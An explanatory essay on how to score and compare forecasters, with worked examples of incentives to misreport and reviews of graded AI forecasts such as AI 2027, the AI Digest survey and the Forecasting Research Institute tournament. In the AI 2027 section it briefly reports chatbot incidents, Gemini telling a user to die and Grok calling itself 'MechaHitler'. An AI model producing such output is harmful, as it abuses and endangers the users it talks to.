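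When people choose their own questions, researchers adjust for difficulty. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on each question and divides by the spread of the scores. Because the spread depends on the outcome, dividing by it can reward misreporting, just as dividing by a baseline's score can in a skill score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) only subtracts, using the median of the 11 most recent forecasts by other people, which also accounts for news. ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives AI systems about 500 new questions every two weeks, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Since March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench has converted the adjusted average into an index, 100 × (1 − √average), on which always forecasting 50% would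 score about 50.

Scoring only part of a question's lifetime can also reward people for forecasts they don't believe. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open averaged scores only up to the day a question resolved, a mistake Metaculus avoids with its Moon landing question. In one of their examples, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by starting at 74%. On a similar site, a forecaster in the top 1% explained why a high forecast was appealing on a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company. A YES would soon earn many points, while a NO would take years, and by then the forecaster would no longer care.

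### Prizes for first place

Forecasters who want to come first have a reason to exaggerate. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two people competing on a single question. One believes the event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, and she gives that a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

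Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chances of winning or placing well. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he had modeled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning".

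Gambling helps a forecaster most when many questions depend on the same thing. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, an AI system that treated one result of the 2024 US presidential election as certain could have topped a benchmark of political questions about 2025 half the time. For questions about AI, the common factor might be whether progress speeds up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and that each of 100 questions has a 90% chance of resolving YES if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

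| | Progress speeds up | It doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster, 50% on everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler, 90% on everything | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler has a much worse Brier score on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If several people gamble in each direction, one of them will almost certainly win and seem to understand AI deeply. Asking a hundred questions gives little protection because they amount to one large bet. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that one lucky guess can't decide every result.

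Even without gambling, first place is weak evidence of skill. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution of every answer, faced 30 others. When honest, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much above the 10% or so that luck alone would give. The forecaster could raise this to 17.3% by misstating the spread of two of the five forecasts. The incentive to distort forecasts was much smaller with about ten questions. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than people expect to be one of the most accurate contestants, although the better forecaster usually wins when two people compete. A large tournament includes many mediocre forecasters, and one of them will often be lucky enough to beat the best.

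Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without chance cannot always give forecasters a strict incentive to report honestly. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery instead. Each entrant starts with the same chance of winning, which goes up or down depending on how much better or worse their score is than the average of the others' scores. If the lottery uses the Brier score, the woman who believes 80% would put her chance of winning at 50.5% if she reported 80%, and at 49.4% if she reported 95%.

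If there is only one question, the winner of this lottery is almost random. When there are many, the organizers can hold a lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's forecasts on the others. Questions about AI progress rarely meet that condition.

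Contests also discourage people from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use the explanations. Metaculus had to require at least three comments from each participant in a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. Sempere and Lawsen heard from one top-ten forecaster who had started to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money. A probability without reasons can still score well, but readers learn less from it.

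### Judging only the dramatic cases

Most people check old forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though a higher court later cleared the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on such occasions favors those who always predict disaster.

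In one simulation, a computer drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with an average of 0. A third of the variance came from a signal that a good forecaster could see, and the rest was unpredictable. The perfect forecaster reported the signal. A second forecaster ignored it and always said 0. The third, the extremist, always added 2.5 to the signal.

| Average error (lower is better) | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
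|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist did by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the highest 5%. Very high outcomes happen mostly when the unpredictable part is high, so even a perfect forecast tends to be too low. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast averaged 0.67 and the extremist's averaged 3.17, so the extremist was closer.

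The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose each year of a century has a 10% chance of a financial crisis, and crises occur in ten of those years. Every year, one economist forecasts a 10% chance and an alarmist forecasts 90%.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Economist (10%) | Alarmist (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 crisis years | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| The 90 quiet years | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All 100 years | 0.09 | 0.73 |

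Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that alarmist economic forecasters risk very little. Nobody checks their predictions while the economy is doing well, and a crisis brings them television interviews and book sales. Similarly, checking AI forecasts only after sudden advances would favor people who always expect them, and checking only after disappointing years would favor permanent skeptics.

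Tichy's remedy is to group cases by forecast and then look at what happened. A crisis came in 10% of the years when the alarmist said 90%, which exposes the exaggeration, and in 10% of the years when the economist said 10%. Grouping by outcome instead can make even a flawless forecast look biased. For example, a supermarket that looks only at items that had no sales on a given day will find that it overestimated demand for every one, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero.

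Grouping questions by forecast probability tests only calibration, so a forecaster who always gives the base rate will pass. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favorites wins, which is 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster looks poorly calibrated. But they gave the eventual pope ten times the base rate, and their Brier score over all 100 questions is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. An evaluator should therefore compare proper scores over all the questions as well as checking calibration.

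If an audience cares much more about disasters than about quiet years, we can give more weight to high thresholds, such as losses above $100 billion, in the continuous ranked probability score. The score remains proper if we fix the weights beforehand and count every case, including those in which nothing happened, because the forecaster is then scored at every threshold whatever the outcome.

Question writers can make the same mistake as audiences. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about simulated worlds, warns against choosing worlds so that the true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If an event normally has a 20% chance on average, a forecaster who knows this but not how the worlds were chosen will say 20%, and will score worse on those worlds than someone who always says 50%. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting questions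 into easy and hard according to how uncertain the average forecast was, without using the answers.

Selecting questions that have already resolved can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues found a test set of questions resolved by January 2024 that included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved so early as YES, so an AI system that knew how the researchers had chosen the questions could have answered it without forecasting. At least 3.8% of that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% of another. A question set can also lean too heavily on one topic. About half of the 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts, so a good average score there might be weak evidence of how well a system forecasts developments in AI.

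### Paying for theories that could be wrong

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that preferring theories that could turn out false, as Popper advised, does not screen out experts who know nothing. In the paper's model, Alice wants to hire an expert, Bob, but can't tell whether he knows anything. She pays him for a theory that rules something out, and fines him if what he ruled out happens.

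In the simplest version, Alice will draw one ball from an urn with balls of ten colors, and Bob must name a color that won't come up. Suppose she pays him 10 to accept and fines him 100 if he is wrong. An informed Bob knows what is in the urn and names the rarest color, which makes up at most a tenth of the balls. His expected fine is therefore at most 10, so he never expects to lose by accepting.

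An ignorant Bob can name a color at random. Whichever ball Alice draws, he has a one in ten chance of naming its color, so his expected fine is 10 and he doesn't expect to lose either. If Alice offers less, he will stay away, but so will the informed Bob whenever the ten colors are equally common. Asking for bolder theories doesn't help. If Bob has to rule out three colors, Alice must pay 30 to be sure of attracting an informed Bob, and an ignorant Bob can again break even by picking three at random.

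Collecting more data doesn't help either. In the full model the observations go on forever, and Bob's theory must always rule out something that could still happen. If Alice is watching coin flips, Bob can pick a random sequence of 10 heads and tails and predict that the first 10 flips won't match it. He does the same for the next 11 flips, the 12 after that, and so on. The chance of a match is 1/1,024 for the first sequence, 1/2,048 for the second, and so on, which adds up to 1/512. The theory can always still be refuted, but the chance that it ever will be is below 0.2%, whatever sequence the coin produces. Bob can make this risk as small as he likes by starting with longer sequences, so no fine is large enough to deter him.

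Several assumptions that sound extreme only make Bob's task harder: Alice has unlimited data, she can set any fine, and Bob, who is ignorant, judges every plan by the worst data that could follow. He succeeds because he picks his theory at random, and no single set of data is bad for all the theories he might have picked. The result also depends on Alice paying the same for any theory that survives, however little it ruled out, and insisting on terms that an informed expert would accept whatever the truth is. The terms must be acceptable to the expert even when all ten colors are equally common and knowing this doesn't help the expert name one that won't come up.

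Contracts that reward theories for fitting the data work no better. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, under some technical conditions, if an informed expert would always accept such a contract, an ignorant expert will accept it too. Calibration tests have a similar weakness. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) cites Foster and Vohra's proof that someone who knows nothing about the data can pass a calibration test in the long run by choosing forecasts with a random device.

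Olszewski and Sandroni found a contract that separates an informed Bob from an ignorant one. Alice pays Bob a little in advance and fines him if a very long run of white swans ends with a swan of another color. She sets the length of the run so that, according to Bob's own theory, this is very unlikely. An informed Bob accepts because he trusts his theory. An ignorant Bob refuses because, however he picks his theory, some run is long enough to get him fined under nearly every theory he might announce. But he refuses only because he fears this worst case, which may be extremely unlikely, so the contract has little practical use.

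Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, reply that real experts can do more research. In their example there are two possible states of the world, and Bob must name the one that won't occur. Alice pays him 250, but fines him 600 if he is wrong. If Bob is informed, he can pay 50 to run a test that is right 75% of the time.

| | Expected fine | Cost of research | Expected profit |
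|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant Bob, guessing | 300 | – | −50 |
| Informed Bob who finds the states about equally likely | 150 | 50 | +50 |
| Informed Bob who gives one state a chance of one third or less | 200 or less | 0 | +50 or more |

Alice can now offer terms that would lose money for anyone without a clear opinion. An informed expert without one can do research to form it, so only the informed Bob accepts. The argument requires research to be affordable and informative, which may hold for a forecast of next year's exam scores but is much less clear for AI in 2050. It also assumes that an ignorant Bob knows he is ignorant or, if he has opinions, that Alice knows what they are. Whitmeyer and Zhang concede that if she doesn't, no contract can always keep him out, because an ignorant person who is sure of himself will accept any terms that an equally confident expert would.

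Alice could also pay Bob for how much his forecast improves on a baseline. If the baseline gives each of the ten colors 10%, an ignorant Bob might put 1% on a random color and 11% on each of the others. He earns 0.14 bits if the ball is one of the other nine colors and loses 3.32 if it is the color he picked. Because he picks at random, he loses 0.21 bits on average whichever ball Alice draws. An informed Bob expects to gain unless the colors are equally common. In that case he would only repeat the baseline, which earns nothing, and Alice has no reason to pay him for it. The impossibility result no longer matters once we accept that an expert with nothing to add to the baseline may stay away.

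Alice can also hire two experts and compare them. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein based on the ratio of the probabilities that the two experts gave to what happened, which amounts to the difference between their log scores. If only one expert knows the true process, either the test identifies that expert or the two have made nearly the same forecasts.

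### Which questions are worth answering

A forecaster can earn plenty of credit on questions whose answers would make no difference to anybody. For readers who care about a larger question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, a smaller question is worth asking if its answer is likely to change what they believe about the larger one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, measured this as the value of information. If U is the larger event and c is a YES on the smaller question, then

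value of information = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here P(U|c) is the probability of U after a YES, and D measures how far a belief has moved, from p to q:

D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also the credit in bits that a forecaster can expect for giving a probability of q against a baseline of p, if q is correct. The value of information is therefore how much people expect their log score on U to improve if they learn the answer to the smaller question. It can't exceed the value of learning U itself, so McCaslin and colleagues report it as a percentage of that maximum.

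Take someone who gives U a 10% chance, for whom the maximum is 0.469 bits.

| Smaller question | Chance of YES | P(U) after YES | P(U) after NO | Value (bits) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible warning sign | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.064 | 13.6% |
| Dramatic long shot | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| Near certainty | 99% | 10.05% | 5% | 0.0002 | 0.05% |
| Even odds, barely related | 50% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 0.0002 | 0.04% |

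The long shot would completely change this person's mind if it happened, but it almost certainly won't. The near certainty is again the safe claim, because they would learn much only if it turned out to be wrong.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000. In interviews of about an hour, they asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the extinction risk. A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

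Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers and rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts to shortlist questions, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those. The researchers could compare 13 of the study's questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the study's were about nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

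The highest-scoring of the 2030 questions was whether AI systems would shut many people out of something essential, such as their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It received 3.55% of the maximum score. The highest-scoring popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence, received 0.28%. Popular questions about AI-made movies and chess-playing language models received 0.00%.

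The ratio of nine comes from very few people, and one respondent's strong opinion greatly raised the top question's score. Without that question, the ratio calculated from the published averages would still be about seven in favor of the study's own 2030 questions. The comparison was also uneven, because several of the study's questions were shortlisted because the same eight people had found them informative, while the popular questions were included because many users had forecast them. McCaslin and colleagues add that forecasting sites aren't trying to find questions of this kind, so a method designed to find them ought to do better.

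The scores also depend on whose beliefs we use. The superforecasters gave extinction an average chance of 0.25%, and a separate group of 11 experts gave it 16.8%. The experts' highest-scoring question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AGI that met certain tests of alignment. It scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The experts also found questions that take longer to resolve far more informative. Those for 2050 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, and those for 2030 scored 0.63%.

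A high value of information shows only that people expect to change their minds. Many respondents struggled to give consistent conditional forecasts. Some implied that extinction and a warning sign together were more likely than extinction alone, and the researchers had to ask them to revise. Nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are over decades. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether their estimates of extinction risk have moved as far as they predicted. The institute has also tried the method on baseball games, where the answers come much sooner.

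## AI forecasts specific enough to grade

Several groups have made AI forecasts with numbers and deadlines and later checked them. The results show how fast AI has progressed, but they are much weaker evidence of who can forecast it, because many of the forecasts lacked a probability or a baseline.

### The pace of AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described how AI might progress from the spring of 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and gave numbers where they could. In February 2026, they graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

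They measured pace, where 100% means that something moved as fast as in the scenario. If a company's sales doubled in twelve months instead of the scenario's six, the pace would be 50%. The average pace across categories of prediction was between 58% and 66%, and they settled on about 65%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

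| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

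The overall figure depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors used categories to keep computing power from dominating. That is reasonable, but readers would have more reason to trust the choice if the authors had announced it along with the scenario.

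Another choice was whether to compare progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time with the forecasters' model or with their published graph, which contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the model implied, but 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed.

The worst-performing item was how much AI speeds up software work at AI companies. After the scenario came out, METR ran a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The authors then lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the year. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them attributed the item's low figure of 17% mostly to this revision. AI Futures Project has said the grade was arguably too harsh.

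A preliminary update in July 2026 put the overall pace at about 75% of the scenario's. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a faster pace on one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, the speedup came five months ahead of the scenario's schedule, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, anyone who concluded in February that events were moving a third slower than the scenario had reason to reconsider by November.

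### What a pace leaves out

A pace compares the world with the scenario, but it is a poor measure of how good the forecasts were. Two wrong predictions with paces of 0.5 and 1.5 have an average pace of 1, the same as two correct ones.

It also lacks a baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast of no change from 72% would have missed by 2.5 points, while AI 2027 missed by 10.5. On revenue, AI 2027 did much better than a forecast of no change. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, so predicting no change would have missed by over $14 billion, while AI 2027 missed by about $2 billion. But tripling the 2024 figure would have given $16.5 billion, which was almost as close.

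The scenario gives no probabilities either. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they roughly expected a pace below 1. It would therefore be unfair to treat every shortfall as a failed forecast, or to give them full credit for every hit when nobody knows how confident they were.

Some things that are easy to grade have an uncertain connection to the larger forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that METR's task lengths have "huge weaknesses" as a guide to when AI will be able to take over coding. Nobody knows what task length, if any, would correspond to that ability. They now prefer to extrapolate the speedup AI gives programmers, which is closer to what they want to know but much harder to measure.

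### The qualitative predictions

AI 2027's authors judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, a much better result than 65%. One explanation is that AI 2027 got the general direction of events right but predicted everything too soon. Another is that predictions without numbers are easier to grade as correct.

Some of the predictions that passed were easy. One long passage describes how companies train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to obey a written specification. The authors comment that this "was already true at the time we published" and was an easy prediction. The scenario also said that companies would update their models "frequently" after training. One reader, who took this to mean every day or week, gave it a B− or a B. The scenario also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams.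 The authors didn't find especially much of this, but considered the spirit of the prediction correct because people were using agents more autonomously.

Qualitative claims that ruled out more tended to do worse. The scenario imagined the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the lead among the top American companies is 0 to 2 months. It also said that deployed models would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behavior that users deliberately provoke, and the authors couldn't decide whether the Grok incident counted, because users had prompted some of the behavior but not all of it.

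Looseness therefore seems to explain a good part of the difference, but not all of it, because some of the loose claims could have failed. AI 2027 predicted that personal assistants able to order a meal would struggle to find users while coding agents began to transform programming. Anthropic's Claude Code was soon earning over $500 million a year and the assistants did struggle, but someone could sensibly have bet on the reverse when the prediction was made.

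How much credit this deserves depends on what informed people expected in April 2025, but nobody asked them. If a few outsiders had put a probability on each sentence when the scenario came out, they would have given about 99% to the claims that were already true, so those claims would have earned no credit. The claim about coding agents might have earned a good deal.

### The 2025 survey

In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people gave numerical forecasts of where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040.

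Epoch AI published the medians and outcomes. The last two columns compare the median's error with that of someone who predicted no change.

| | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
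| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on everything except public concern. A no-change forecast is easy to beat for benchmark records, yet the median beat it only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified.

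The outcomes are not fully reliable. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from a Google model that may not have been the best one available. Some respondents had predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum according to the survey form's figures.

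The largest surprise was revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole year, which would be lower than annualized revenue, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did so, while nine clearly meant annualized revenue. The form also gave respondents an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, so extrapolating the usual growth rate would also have produced a forecast that was much too low.

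Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose.

| Danger | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The median forecasts for the three settled questions have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Someone who expected the ratings to stay the same, and gave each change a 10% chance, would have scored 0.81. Neither comparison proves much, because there are only three questions and all of them concern one company's decisions. On the weapons question, many respondents doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat. They also wrongly expected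 that a model wouldn't give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, which was the other way to reach a "high" rating.

The persuasion question became void in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped the category. Leaving out a void question does no harm if the reason it became void is unrelated to the answer. But OpenAI both set the ratings and chose which categories to keep, so a forecaster who had good reason to expect "high" could have lost credit for it.

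Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but their forecasts were about as accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two groups understand the long run equally well. Almost everyone in the survey expected such machines by 2040, so it hardly tested people who think the machines are many decades away. Some people also have late dates because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to real ability. They could predict every score correctly without changing their minds, so these questions could do little to resolve that disagreement.

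### The State of AI Report's hit rate

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 69 have come due: 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

The predictions have deadlines, and the authors grade by them. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. They also marked as a miss a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model. Both predictions would now count as hits if they had no deadlines.

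The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits, predictions that got the direction right but failed some specific condition. This advice matters most for the latest batch, the ten predictions made in 2025, of which two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The hit rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

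Even with perfect grading, we couldn't tell whether 48% is good, because that depends on how likely the predictions seemed to an informed reader when they were made.

| Reader's average probability | Hits the reader would expect out of 69 | What 33 hits would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | Great insight |
| 30% | 21 | Some insight |
| 48% | 33 | None |
| 70% | 48 | Worse judgment than the reader's |

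According to the paper, most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". The paper is probably right that the first or second row is nearer the truth than the last. But without a published baseline for each prediction, we can only guess how much skill the forecasts show.

We also don't know how sure they were. If they were 90% sure of every prediction, their Brier score would be 0.43 with partial hits counted as misses, which is terrible. If they were 50% sure, it would be 0.25, and they would be well calibrated.

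The breakdown by subject has the same weakness. For predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the authors scored 75% on industry and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. They conclude that they are better at predicting what technology companies will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. They may be right, but the gap could also exist because a product launch was more likely than a merger to begin with. The samples are also small, with only ten predictions about industry and four on each of the other two subjects.

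### The existential risk tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. Because participants gave probabilities on a fixed set of questions, their record supports much firmer conclusions than a hit rate. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

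| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

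The experts lead by about six bits if we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no question. This lead is less decisive than it looks because the four questions largely depend on whether language models would improve faster than people thought in 2022. They did, so anyone who leaned toward fast progress gained on all four. Both groups also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on carbon capture, but two fields are too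 few to be sure.

Surprisingly, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and none that it beat the trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have done very badly on the four AI questions, so the overall result doesn't mean that a formula is enough to forecast AI.

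More recent reviews have also found that people underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever these leaders promised in six months to take between six and 18. This allowance was chosen afterwards and is generous, since it lets a prediction take up to three times as long as promised. The period also favored people who always expect fast progress.

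The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose views on long-term risks to believe. So far this hasn't worked, because the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

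### AI and the Millennium Prize

The institute now also runs a regular survey of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it. In August and September 2025 the institute asked the experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only one.

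The question resolves YES if Clay credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, five mathematicians vote on whether the AI's part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without a credible report, the question resolves NO.

One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. The last column shows the chance, at that rate, that anybody would solve another problem by each deadline.

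| By the end of | Median expert, AI only | Historical rate, by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

The median expert gave AI about the same chance of solving one by 2030 as the historical rate implies for all of mathematics. A baseline for AI alone would have been lower, so the forecast was bolder than that comparison suggests. Experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave a chance of 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

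AI reached that point within about a year. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on August 28, 2026, OpenAI set around 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Within 88 hours they had proved that the equations sometimes break down. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several such checks the next day and confirmed the proof.

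In substance, the answer is YES, more than a year before the first deadline, but the written criteria depend on what the Clay Mathematics Institute reports. In September, Clay's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called that problem "apparently" settled. In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the announcement that a Riemann proof "had been found and formally verified", but added that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. A lenient judge could accept this as a credible report of a solution, while a strict one could object that Clay has so far welcomed announcements without confirming a solution itself. Because Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann proof, it may also need the vote of five mathematicians, whereas OpenAI's agents would count as AI finding a solution.

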